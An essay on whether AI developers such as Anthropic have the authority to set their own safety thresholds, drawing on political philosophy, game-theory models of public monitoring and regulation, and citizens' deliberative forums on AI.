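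Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions, and he includes a chatbot's decisions about which requests to refuse. By this definition, Anthropic governs when it decides which biology questions Fable 5.2 will answer, though a developer might object that it only sells products. Releasing a model is less obviously governing, because a carmaker doesn't govern drivers when it judges its brakes to be safe. But carmakers have to meet safety standards that regulators wrote, and Anthropic did what a regulator would normally do when it wrote the CB-2 threshold itself.

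Lazar doesn't think terms of service solve the problem either. People often have no reasonable alternative to accepting them, and they can't consent on behalf of others who will bear some of the burden.

### What developers would have to explain

Lazar argues that developers must be able to explain their decisions if the public asks. They don't have to explain every decision, and it can be enough to explain how they make decisions of a certain kind. The explanation should suit a reasonably competent citizen who makes some effort to follow it. Lazar does not expect developers to explain how a model's billions of internal values produce an answer, which even researchers don't fully understand.

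She does need to know what rules the decision-makers applied, what evidence they used and who was responsible. Lazar gives the example of Robodebt, an automated system that averaged people's income over time and sent thousands of Australians demands to repay welfare benefits. Suppose someone earned nothing for six months while receiving benefits, then earned $26,000 in the next six months. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, their income would be $1,000 a fortnight, so they would seem to have been overpaid. People can see what is wrong with this rule without understanding software, but they need to know that the system is using it.

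The table applies Lazar's criteria to Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2.

| What a citizen needs to know | What Anthropic has made public |
|---|---|
| The rule | The CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic wrote and reworded in 2026 |
| The evidence | A summary of weaknesses that expert red-teamers found |
| Whether Anthropic treats similar cases alike | It treats models as having reached CB-1 when it is unsure, but not CB-2 |
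| Whether a small change would reverse the verdict | No stated level of performance that would have done so |
| Who decided, and on whose authority | Anthropic, under its own policy |

Anthropic could fill some of these gaps without helping a weapons team, for example by explaining why uncertainty leads to the stricter classification at CB-1 but not at CB-2. There may be a good reason, such as the more serious consequences of wrongly declaring a model to be at CB-2, and a competent citizen could judge that reason without knowing any virology. Better explanations wouldn't give Anthropic the authority to set the threshold, but would only make it easier to see that nobody had given it that authority.

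### Medicines and military secrets

People accept medical treatments that they don't understand, and sometimes ones that nobody understands. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. Most patients would choose an unexplained treatment over an explained one if it worked better. Developers could argue that the public should judge safety decisions by their results too.

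Lazar replies that this argument would also justify a wise and kindly dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow. He explains that medicine is different because researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials and follow the results over time. In a good health system, patients also have reason to trust their doctors, partly because doctor and patient want the same thing. By contrast, if a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts that he will reoffend, nobody can check whether he would have done so if released.

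Outsiders can test some safety claims by their results, as researchers test drugs. If outsiders attack a model's safeguards 1,000 times and the safeguards stop 990 of the attacks, the public has some evidence that the safeguards work, even if the developer keeps their design secret. The testers would need to repeat the attacks as attackers improved, just as researchers keep monitoring a drug after its approval.

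The CB-2 verdict is more like the detention case, because if a developer withholds a model, nobody learns whether it would have helped to create a weapon. If the developer releases it, a year without an attack proves almost nothing. The developer's interests also only partly match the public's. Anthropic has earned some trust by publishing its own failures, though it discovered some of them late. So under Lazar's conditions, the public has much less reason to tolerate opacity about CB-2 than about the design of a filter.

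Anthropic can't publish all of its evidence, because some of it would help people build weapons. Lazar discusses a similar problem with armies that use AI. An army shouldn't explain its decisions to the enemy, but this doesn't weaken its duty to explain them to elected representatives in a secure setting.

A legislative committee could examine the redacted parts of Anthropic's risk reports in the same way. Current practice is far from this. When Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic about its incidents, for instance, the company declined to release its logs. Anthropic might respond differently to a committee with secure facilities and a duty to oversee AI than it did to one member of Congress. But citizens can't rely on their representatives to examine the evidence if the developer decides what they may see.

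### Good performance and public authorship

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good results don't establish who gave a company the right to make the rules. He uses "legitimacy" to mean public acceptance, and cites Beetham for a definition based on widespread belief, although Beetham had argued against defining it that way. Abiri's objection is therefore partly a prediction that people will resist rules that none of their own institutions wrote, even if the rules work well.

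Abiri's main evidence is social media. Platforms made it much easier for people to publish their views and organise, yet the public increasingly asked why a few firms should control what others could say and see. In response, Meta set up an Oversight Board to review its content decisions. Like a court, the Board has a charter, gives written reasons and aims to set precedents. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary. He argues that they help to justify how Meta moderates speech, but don't justify Meta or its Board having so much power over it.

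The objection applies easily to AI developers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has numbered versions and announced changes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports. Abiri uses "thin legality" for the outward forms of law, which include public and stable rules, consistent application and professional routines. He lists system cards among the documents that can help provide them. He uses "thick legality" for rules that a political community has written through institutions it recognises. For example, if a legislature or regulator defined CB-2, Anthropic would have to test its models against a definition it could not change.

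Abiri describes research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in which legal form alone made policies seem more legitimate to respondents, even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri concludes that legal form can be useful, but the result also suggests that relying on public acceptance is risky. If proper legal form can make censorship more acceptable, a well-organised system card might do the same for a weak safety argument. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish rules that don't constrain them or hold consultations that give participants no real say.

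Abiri's prediction is less well supported than his distinction between performance and authorisation. Power without public authorship can evidently last a long time. Meta has faced years of criticism and new regulation, but billions of people still use its platforms, and the company still writes most of the rules on them. Abiri's definition would also require him to call that power legitimate if the public stopped objecting. To say it still lacked something, he would need a claim about justified legitimacy, such as Lazar's premise that only democratic authorisation gives anyone the right to govern.

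Developers can also reply that they have some authorisation. California's elected legislature requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it chose to let them set their own thresholds. Legislatures often delegate technical decisions, and a legislature that can take the power back keeps control. This is a fair point about California, but a pandemic would not stop at the state's borders, and people elsewhere have no vote there. The legislature also did not approve CB-2 itself, so its authority supports Anthropic's duty to have a threshold more clearly than it supports the threshold Anthropic chose.

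### Trustworthiness as the aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, thinks that more trust is the wrong aim, though companies and governments often talk about building public trust in AI. In her view, people should trust those who are trustworthy and no one else. The investors whom Bernard Madoff defrauded, for example, would have been better off trusting less. O'Neill argues that institutions should try to be trustworthy and give people usable evidence that they are. They can also make themselves vulnerable, like a shop that takes back unwanted socks without asking questions. An AI developer could similarly agree in advance to withdraw a model if outside testers disproved one of its safety claims.

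A company that wants trust can win it by advertising, without making the changes in behavior that trustworthiness requires. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) stresses that trust and trustworthiness both change over time. The paper is about people who use AI systems, but the same is true of people who judge developers. For example, when Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, it gave people a reason to reconsider their trust.

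Regulators can also overlook trustworthiness. According to Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, the EU conflated the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. The two are distinct for developers, because a model might pose an acceptable risk even though its developer lied about the tests, and an honest developer might build a model that is too dangerous to release.

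Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes the trustworthiness of AI systems as fundamental to democratic governance. But a trustworthy developer would not automatically have the right to govern. If a skilled and honest gardener trims a neighbour's hedge without asking her, she may trust him completely, and he may do a better job than she would have done, but it was still her decision. O'Neill's advice helps citizens to place their trust well and would remove much of Williams's worry about manufactured acceptance, but it doesn't settle who should decide how much risk the public has to bear.

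### "Legitimacy before protection" in North Carolina

Governments may also gain trust by publishing information about AI before they give people any way to act on it. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) call this possibility "legitimacy before protection" in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study of how North Carolina governs its agencies' AI systems.

The researchers interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026. They also examined 49 documents from 19 states. For each policy, they asked whether it had taken effect and whether it gave rights to the people affected or only imposed duties on officials.

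North Carolina's agencies must already inventory and monitor their AI systems. The state's framework says that an agency "shall provide notice" to people whom its use of AI may affect, but it also says it creates no enforceable right, so a benefits claimant who wasn't notified couldn't use it to enforce that duty. The roadmap makes 25 recommendations, each with an owner and a date, but its proposals for public feedback and for disclosure in benefits decisions were still advisory in September 2026. Claimants could use the ordinary appeals process, but those who don't know that an agency used AI have little reason to question the AI's role.

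Gaikwad and colleagues have not shown that these policies made people more trusting. They interviewed officials, not residents, and they describe "legitimacy before protection" as a risk to test. One council member told them that trust had become "a framework for policy", which is evidence of the council's aim but not of its success. Officials may also have had practical reasons to start with inventories. Agencies were short of staff, and the executive branch can order them to keep records, while some enforceable rights need a vote in the legislature.

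The researchers describe what would support each explanation. If the state is simply working in stages, it should name an office with the power to act on complaints as part of the feedback mechanism due in December 2026, and legislators should advance bills that match the recommendations during the 2027 session. If officials are putting off the difficult part, they will repeat their commitments when the deadlines arrive. If legitimacy has come before protection, officials will cite the roadmap or the public dashboards as evidence that people are already protected, or as a reason to wait.

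Gaikwad and colleagues also suggest four questions for any policy: who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. Their study doesn't cover developers, but the questions suit safety claims well. A system card usually includes a lot about possible harms and some information about who might suffer them, but it doesn't provide a citizen who disputes the CB-2 verdict with a body that must hear her complaint and could overturn the result.

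There is little sign so far that system cards have reassured the American public in this way. The risk may be greater among legislators, who could treat a long system card as proof that someone has the problem under control. Researchers could test this by checking whether legislators who oppose new rules cite developers' reports as their reason.

### If the outcomes are good

An instrumentalist about legitimacy thinks that power is justified by its results. Lazar cites the philosopher Richard Arneson, who has defended a purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy. On this kind of view, if Anthropic is better than anyone else at deciding which models are safe, it should decide, regardless of who authorised it.

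The argument is at its strongest when mistakes could kill many people. Suppose that a developer's experts would wrongly release a catastrophic model once in 10,000 decisions, while a democratically authorised body would do so once in 1,000. If each such mistake killed a million people, the expected difference per decision would be

1,000,000 × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000) = 900 deaths.

Few people would accept 900 extra deaths so that the right body could make the decision. Anyone who says authorisation always comes first has to explain why people should accept those deaths.

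Lazar accepts that a valuable enough goal can justify power that lacks legitimacy or authority, but only if nobody could achieve a comparable result by less objectionable means. Even then, he thinks something regrettable would remain. The example above leaves out a third option, in which an authorised body employs the same experts or sets the rules for them. The US Congress has done something like this with monetary policy. It set the Federal Reserve's goals by law and can change them, while economists at the central bank decide on interest rates. Most Americans couldn't check the economists' models, but they can find out who gave the bank its powers and vote for people who could change them.

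Lazar also claims that illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely in the long run. This is plausible, since people who answer to nobody have fewer chances to discover their mistakes. But it is a prediction, and democratic bodies can also be slow or badly informed. An elected government might lower safety standards to win votes or beat a foreign competitor, and a careful company might then do better. In an emergency that left no time to consult anyone, the instrumentalist would probably be right that the most competent people should act.

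Instrumentalists hold that the right to govern comes from good results, so their view, even if correct, would not show that trust gives developers that right. A developer's right would depend on its competence, whether or not the public trusted it. Instrumentalists therefore need evidence of how well developers judge danger. For a verdict such as CB-2, the developer whose competence is in question holds most of that evidence.

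## What do developers gain or lose if the public stops checking?

An instrumentalist would let developers decide which AI models are safe as long as they judge danger well, but a company might judge it less carefully if nobody checked. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility with a mathematical model in which users decide how often to check on AI developers, and developers decide whether to pay for safety. When nobody checks, a developer in the model can earn slightly more by cutting safety, but it earns nothing if users then notice and leave.

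### Trust as reduced monitoring

In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as reduced monitoring, so that one party trusts another to the extent that it has stopped checking what the other does. They take the idea partly from Luhmann, who thought that trust saves people the effort of working out everything that could go wrong. They object that many game-theory models equate trust with cooperation, such as handing money to a stranger, when cooperation is one of trust's effects.

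In the model, anyone who doesn't read a system card counts as trusting its developer, although not all of them do. This describes their attitudes poorly, but a developer that nobody checks has the same incentives whatever the public's reasons for not checking.

Checking less can benefit both sides. Perret and colleagues simulated pairs of players who deal with each other repeatedly and sometimes make mistakes. If both players check every move and retaliate, one accidental lapse ends their cooperation. A player who has come to trust the other, and checks only occasionally, may miss the lapse and keep cooperating. Perret and colleagues found that this kind of trust helped cooperation most when the temptation to cheat was high.

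### Five kinds of user

Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study animal behaviour, doesn't assume that players work out their best move. Each player follows a strategy, collects payoffs and now and then copies someone who is earning more, so successful strategies spread. In a very large population, if x is the share of users who follow a strategy, then

rate of change of x = x × (payoff of that strategy − average payoff of all users).

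This seems a reasonable picture of people who never study AI policy but see their friends use a chatbot without checking anything and come to no harm.

In the model of Bashir and colleagues, one user deals with one developer for ten rounds. The developer is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. The user follows one of five strategies:

- adopt the product in every round and never check
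- never adopt it
- check every round, and stop using the product if it was unsafe in the round before
- start by checking every round, but after three safe rounds in a row check only a quarter of the time
- start by checking every round, but after three unsafe rounds in a row check only a quarter of the time.

Users who have left a developer keep checking in case it improves, which is why the last strategy can save them effort.

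In the researchers' simulations, a user gains 4 from each round with a safe product and loses 0.8 from each round with an unsafe one. A developer gains 4 whenever a user adopts its product. Making the product safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5 a round, while a developer with an unsafe product is penalized for each round in which someone adopts it. The table shows the average payoffs per round, in arbitrary units, when the penalty is 0.1 and each check lowers the user's payoff by 0.1.

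| User's strategy | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Developer, if safe | Developer, if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never checks | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Checks every round | 3.9 | −0.18 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Checks less after safe rounds | 3.95 | −0.18 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Checks less after unsafe rounds | 3.9 | −0.13 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

For example, an unsafe developer that meets a user who checks every round earns 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 in the first round. The user then leaves, so the developer earns nothing in the other nine rounds and averages 0.39 per round.

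### How many people need to check?

If every user trusts without checking, a developer that cuts safety saves 0.5 and pays only 0.1 in penalties, so it earns 3.9 instead of 3.5. If every user checks, cutting safety reduces its income from 3.5 to 0.39. A safe developer earns 3.5 either way, but checking protects it from rivals that would otherwise undercut it.

Suppose that the only users are those who never check and those who check every round, and that a share q of them check. Safety is then the more profitable choice if

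3.5 > 3.9 × (1 − q) + 0.39 × q,

which is true when q is above 0.4 ÷ 3.51, or about 11%. Bashir and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from their payoffs. A small minority of vigilant users could keep every developer safe, and the other 89% would be protected for nothing.

The 11% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If safety cost 2 instead of 0.5, about 54% of users would have to check. If only half of the checkers left after finding a fault, about 23% would have to check. People may well stay, as they kept flying after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

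The researchers also did not fit the model to data, so 11% is not an estimate of the share of Americans who need to monitor Anthropic. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models of AI development and regulation for neglecting the social context. It lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question, and that effect is much of what we would want to know after the incidents of 2026.

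### Leaving the checking to others

Once all developers are safe, a user who never checks earns 4 and a user who checks every round earns 3.9. Each checker would do better to stop and rely on the rest, which economists call free-riding. As checkers copy the users who earn more, the share of users who check falls below 11%, and cutting safety becomes profitable for developers again.

Checking becomes worthwhile again only after some developers have become unsafe. With an unsafe developer, a checker suffers one bad round instead of ten, which raises her average payoff by 0.72 a round before the checks are counted. The checks lower her payoff by 0.1 a round with any developer, so she does better than a truster when more than 0.1 ÷ 0.72, or about 14%, of developers are unsafe. The shares of users who check and developers who are safe can cycle around 11% and 86%, so some users are always being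 harmed. Bashir and colleagues rule out this balance point, but their reason applies only if unsafe AI still benefits its users, and with these values it harms them.

The erosion may be slow, because players in the researchers' simulations of 100 users and 100 developers respond only weakly to differences in payoff. A checker who compares herself with a truster earning 0.1 more has only a 50.25% chance of copying him. A user who checks less after good conduct earns 3.95, which also narrows the gap with trusters.

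A cunning developer could behave well until users relaxed. Perret and colleagues include players who do this, but the developers in *Trust or Check?* cannot change their conduct. With the same payoffs, suppose a developer is safe for three rounds and unsafe for the remaining seven, and its user checks a quarter of the time once she trusts it. On average she would use the unsafe product for (1 − 0.75⁷) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 3.47 rounds before she caught it and left. The developer would earn

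(3 × 3.5 + 3.47 × 3.9) ÷ 10 ≈ 2.40

a round, well below the 3.5 it would have earned by staying safe. The betrayal would pay only if she checked less than about 4% of the time. Rare checks can therefore deter a developer, provided that it can't predict them and that users really do leave.

### A penalty larger than the cost of safety

If the penalty rises from 0.1 to 1, an unsafe developer earns 3 from a trusting user and a safe one still earns 3.5, so safety is more profitable even if nobody checks. More generally, Bashir and colleagues prove that a situation in which every developer is safe and every user trusts without checking is stable (small departures from it die out) only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. Under a weaker penalty, complete public trust removes the pressure that kept developers safe.

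This result is bad for the stability version of the thesis, because the penalty produces the outcome and trust merely does no harm. The result also assumes that an unsafe developer pays the penalty in every round in which someone adopts its product, whether or not anyone notices. A penalty of 0.1 is better understood as an average, such as a 10% chance of a fine of 1. Whether real penalties are likely and large enough depends on the regulators.

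Even a large penalty may not help an industry that the public already avoids. If unsafe AI harms its users, it is also stable for nobody to adopt AI and for every developer to be unsafe, however large the penalty, because a developer without customers gains nothing by paying for safety. Suppose the penalty is 1, nobody checks and a share x of users adopt. A safe developer earns 4x − 0.5 and an unsafe one earns 3x, so safety is more profitable only if more than half of users adopt.

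Checking can help the industry out of this trap. Someone who never checks should adopt only if at least 17% of developers are safe. Someone who checks every round, with each check reducing her payoff by 0.1, risks only one bad round with each unsafe developer, so adopting is worthwhile for her even when only 5% are safe. Developers that want customers therefore have a reason to make checking easy.

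### What happens when checking becomes expensive

Bashir and colleagues also simulated very large populations that began with equal numbers of each strategy and a penalty of 0.1. When the cost of checking was low, developers quickly became safe, and the most common users were those who check less after unsafe rounds. At a cost of 0.5, the populations cycled. Users stopped checking, developers cut safety, and vigilant users then became more common until developers reformed. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted without checking. Developers took advantage of this, and both safety and adoption collapsed.

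The payoffs explain the pattern. Before subtracting the burden of checking, a user who checks every round gains at most 0.72 a round over one who trusts blindly. If checking reduces her payoff by 0.5 a round, it is worthwhile only if more than 69% of developers are unsafe. If it reduces her payoff by 1, she would do better to trust blindly even if every developer were unsafe, though in that case not using AI at all would be better still.

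The good result at low cost is less secure than it looks, because a penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5 do not meet the paper's condition for stable safety under full trust. Unless checking is completely free, the share of users who don't check will keep growing, and developers will eventually have a reason to cut safety.

Developers stayed safe at higher checking costs when the players learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. Most developers remained safe at a cost of 1, because some users still checked occasionally, but safety collapsed at a cost of 2. When players tried a random strategy 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were safe at a cost of 2. This is partly because three of the five strategies involve checking, so random choice alone makes about 6% of users check, roughly half the share needed in the two-strategy example. Outside the model, academics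 and hobbyists who test AI products out of curiosity might have a similar effect, since they keep checking even when the benefits no longer justify the effort.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make checking easier through standard documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations, and should back this with credible penalties. The advice is sensible, but documents make checking easier only if they contain the information the user needs.

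### Checks that can be wrong

*Trust or Check?* assumes that every check reveals the truth. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption by having some users rely on journalists. Some outlets investigate developers and are usually right, but users pay for the investigation. Others are free and guess at random.

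The more mistakes an investigating outlet makes, the more users must follow it for safety to be profitable for developers. In this model, a developer earns 0.4 when someone adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.1 in many of the simulations. Suppose some users follow the outlet and the rest adopt everything. If the outlet is always right, safety is more profitable when more than 25% of users follow it. That threshold rises to 31% if the outlet is right 90% of the time, and to 50% if it is right 75% of the time. Below 62.5% accuracy, safety is less profitable even if everyone follows the outlet, because too many safe developers get bad reviews and too many unsafe ones get good reviews.

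On a claim such as CB-2, a journalist without access to the unprotected model would do little better than guess.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found the same cycle of vigilance and complacency, in which good journalism leads developers to act safely, users stop paying for the journalism, and unsafe developers return. The outcome also depended on where the populations started, and about 39% of some 1.2 million starting combinations led to only unsafe products and no users.

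Journalists and other commentators also need a reason to investigate. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), commentators gain reputation from correct recommendations and lose it from wrong ones. Under these payoffs, investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than the reputation at stake multiplied by the chance that a guess would be wrong. If users ignore commentators, the commentators only lose money by investigating. Balabanova and colleagues hold the chance of a wrong guess fixed, but in practice it would fall as developers became safer, because a commentator who praised every product without investigating would seldom be wrong.

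### Regulators who may not enforce the rules

*Trust or Check?* includes regulators only as a penalty. An earlier model by several of the same researchers, *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), gives them interests of their own. A regulator receives funding of 4 when users adopt AI, and must decide whether to spend money on enforcement. In the basic version, it always does better not to, because it gets the same funding either way. Larger fines for developers make no difference, since the regulator doesn't impose them.

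Alalawi and colleagues modelled paying regulators for each unsafe developer they caught. This sometimes produced safe products. But once developers were safe, regulators had nobody to catch and could stop enforcing, which let unsafe products return.

A better remedy was for users to adopt AI only if the regulator had a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its funding. If all developers are safe and enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator gains by enforcing once more than 12.5% of users adopt on this condition, because 12.5% of its full funding of 4 is 0.5. In the simulations, this conditional trust led to safe products, active regulators and widespread adoption. It failed when enforcement cost 5, more than the regulator's full funding.

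This supports the checking version of the thesis, since citizens need to know only whether the regulator is doing its job, not whether a particular model is safe. But Alalawi and colleagues assume that reputations are public, accurate and free to look up. When they let users make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation, they also leave out users who trust regardless of it. If looking up a regulator's reputation took any effort, people would be tempted to leave that to others too. Few Americans could now reward METR for good work, because most have probably never heard of it.

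In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the same game as user, developer and regulator. The results depended on the model. In single-round games, conditional trust made players based on OpenAI's GPT-4o more trusting and more compliant. It made players based on Mistral Large less so, and they mostly ended up with unsafe products, lax regulators and no adoption. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first and then slackened, while Mistral Large's slackened at first and then recovered.

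Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the language models were partly repeating attitudes from their training data. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about how people would behave. The agreement among the other models is also weaker evidence than it seems. They share an author, the computer scientist The Anh Han, and many assumptions, so they are closer to versions of one argument than to independent confirmation.

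### Harm to people who never used the product

In all these models of developers and users, the harm from an unsafe product falls on the person who adopts it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that harm to society as a whole would need a substantially different model. The danger behind CB-2 is harm to society. If Opus 5.5 could replace a rare weapons expert, a programmer using it to debug her code would not notice anything wrong.

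An unsafe model would be worth 4 to her, the same as a safe one. She would lose 4 a round if she stopped using it, so she would have no selfish reason to leave, or to check even if checking were free. The 11% of users who are vigilant would no longer deter developers, who feared only the loss of customers. In this case, where unsafe AI still benefits its users and the penalty is below the cost of safety, Bashir and colleagues find that the stable outcome is for everyone to use unsafe AI. Developers keep the extra 0.4 a round.

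Concern for others could change this, but it would have to be strong. Suppose that each round of use causes strangers an average of 40 units of harm, and that the programmer gives harm to a stranger 5% of the weight she gives harm to herself. She then counts the harm as 2 units, which is less than her benefit of 4, so she keeps using the AI model even though it does ten times as much harm as good. The strangers are not subscribers, so they cannot cancel. They can vote or protest, but none of these theoretical models includes either.

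*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models harm that spills over onto a community. Villagers choose between a genie that tells them what they want to hear and one that weighs the harm of each wish and sometimes refuses. They move gradually to the careful genie only as gossip about the damage builds up, and only under certain conditions. One is that the community is small enough to switch before its shared resources run out. Such gossip could work against a chatbot that spreads many small harms, but it would come too late for a weapon that killed thousands of people on first use.

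For harm to third parties, the fine is therefore the main safeguard left in Bashir and colleagues' model. The fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the cost of safety, which is 0.5. If a developer that skimped on safety had a 1% chance of being fined, the fine would have to be more than 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, or over twelve times what the developer earns from a user in a round. If inspectors tested every model before release and never missed a violation, a fine of just over 0.5 would be enough.

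## Can ordinary citizens scrutinise safety claims?

A fine deters a careless developer only if someone can tell that its model is unsafe. A citizen reading a system card in their spare time can't, but a group of citizens with several weekends, a budget and witnesses to question might do better. Political scientists use the term "minipublic" for a small, randomly selected group that studies an issue, deliberates and reports its conclusions.

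### What citizens would have to judge

The claim that Opus 5.5 falls below CB-2 depends on whether the model could replace a rare weapons expert. That is a question of technical fact, and answering it takes training in biology and access to the model without its safeguards. A few weekends of briefing would not give a randomly chosen group either of these.

How much risk of a new weapon to accept is a value judgment. Citizens can make it once experts have told them how likely the harm is and what they would give up to prevent it. To decide whether a company, a regulator or a legislature should make that judgment, citizens need some practical knowledge, such as whether a regulator could hire enough people to test new models every couple of months, but they don't need to know biology.

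Many safety claims mix facts with judgments about risk. For example, OpenAI claims that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Specialists would have to assess what an attacker could do with the forbidden answers the model still gives, but whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on how much harm people are willing to risk.

Laypeople can look for gaps in an argument without settling the scientific questions. For example, they can ask what test result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion, though they might need to know some virology to judge the answer.

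### How a minipublic works

Organisers of citizens' assemblies start by contacting people at random. For a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, balanced by age and sex, according to the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university. The center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a survey of 734 residents and an assembly of 40. If all 734 lived at those addresses, about one in ten of the people contacted replied. People who reply to a letter about AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours, and organisers can't correct for interest as easily as for age.

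Participants then study briefing materials, which outside advisers usually check for balance. They discuss the issue in small groups and draft questions for a panel of experts with competing views. After hearing the answers, they discuss the issue further.

A citizens' jury or assembly finishes by writing recommendations and voting on them. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, participants answer the same questionnaire before and after the event, and researchers measure how their answers change. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses these polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people, notes that large shifts in average opinion are not uncommon and that participants often learn a measurable amount.

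The second questionnaire in a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if it were better informed and had discussed the issue, not what it thinks now. For this reason, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the argument for such polls as "fundamentally counterfactual".

Small juries are an unreliable measure of public opinion. Even if 24 jurors were a random sample, an evenly split vote would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a sample of 319. About 29% of such juries (0.95²⁴) would include nobody who held a view shared by one person in twenty. A jury's written reasons are therefore more useful to outsiders than its vote count.

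### Deliberative polls with AI companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several large deliberative polls with AI companies. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as companies that took part. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing materials.

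Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action, and they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. These are sensible conclusions about how products should behave, but they don't help anyone decide whether a developer's tests were sound.

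Stanford does not say in its announcement who paid for the event. Meta lists it among its own Community Forums, in which it says it "invests". Under Meta's published criteria, a forum topic must pose a real dilemma, and its possible solutions must affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". The second requirement seems to exclude the question of whether a particular model falls below CB-2.

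The wording of a question can also limit what participants are free to conclude. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes a forum of nearly 900 people in five countries. One of its two guiding questions was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?", which assumes that they should. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concluded that the public in these countries broadly supported the company's vision of personalised AI. Participants did attach conditions, including transparency and user controls, and some may have objected to the whole idea, though this question didn't invite them to say so.

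The best figures on what participants learned come from another Meta forum, where 319 Americans discussed AI glasses and similar devices in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the share who answered each knowledge question correctly.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What a language model's "hallucinations" are | 38.4% | 55.0% |
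| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants learned vocabulary much better than they learned how the technology works. This may be because the briefing covered definitions, uses and limitations. Still, people who leave without knowing what data a language model uses are badly placed to judge a weapons evaluation.

Participants gave more considered answers about who should set the rules. Support for having no rules on AI glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. In workplaces and schools, the share who wanted the institution to decide rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. At home, 83.5% wanted people to decide for themselves. Many added that people in a shared space should ask before recording others.

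A control group completed both surveys without attending the forum, but the published report compares the two groups' answers only from before the forum. If support for having no rules had also fallen by five points in the control group, the forum would account for only 6.5 points of the 11.5-point fall among attendees.

In all ten national samples in these forums between 2023 and 2025, more participants saw AI's impact on their lives as positive afterwards than before. The increase ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Stanford University's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that people who joined the 2024 forum also used AI tools more after it.

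People may like AI more once they understand it, which also gives companies a commercial reason to hold public forums. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues that public input would ease anxiety about AI and "boost adoption". Rose works at IBM, though he writes in a personal capacity. A sponsor that wants to increase adoption has little reason to ask participants to examine a safety claim they might reject.

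An AI system also moderated the discussions about glasses. More than 90% of participants agreed that it gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, and that seeing AI as risky lowered their willingness. An AI moderator could therefore deter some of the people most worried about AI from joining a forum on AI safety.

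Meta says its earlier forum on the metaverse directly influenced its decision to add "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for its virtual worlds. In its summaries of the 2024 and 2025 AI forums, Meta names no resulting changes, although it says public input can take time to affect its decisions.

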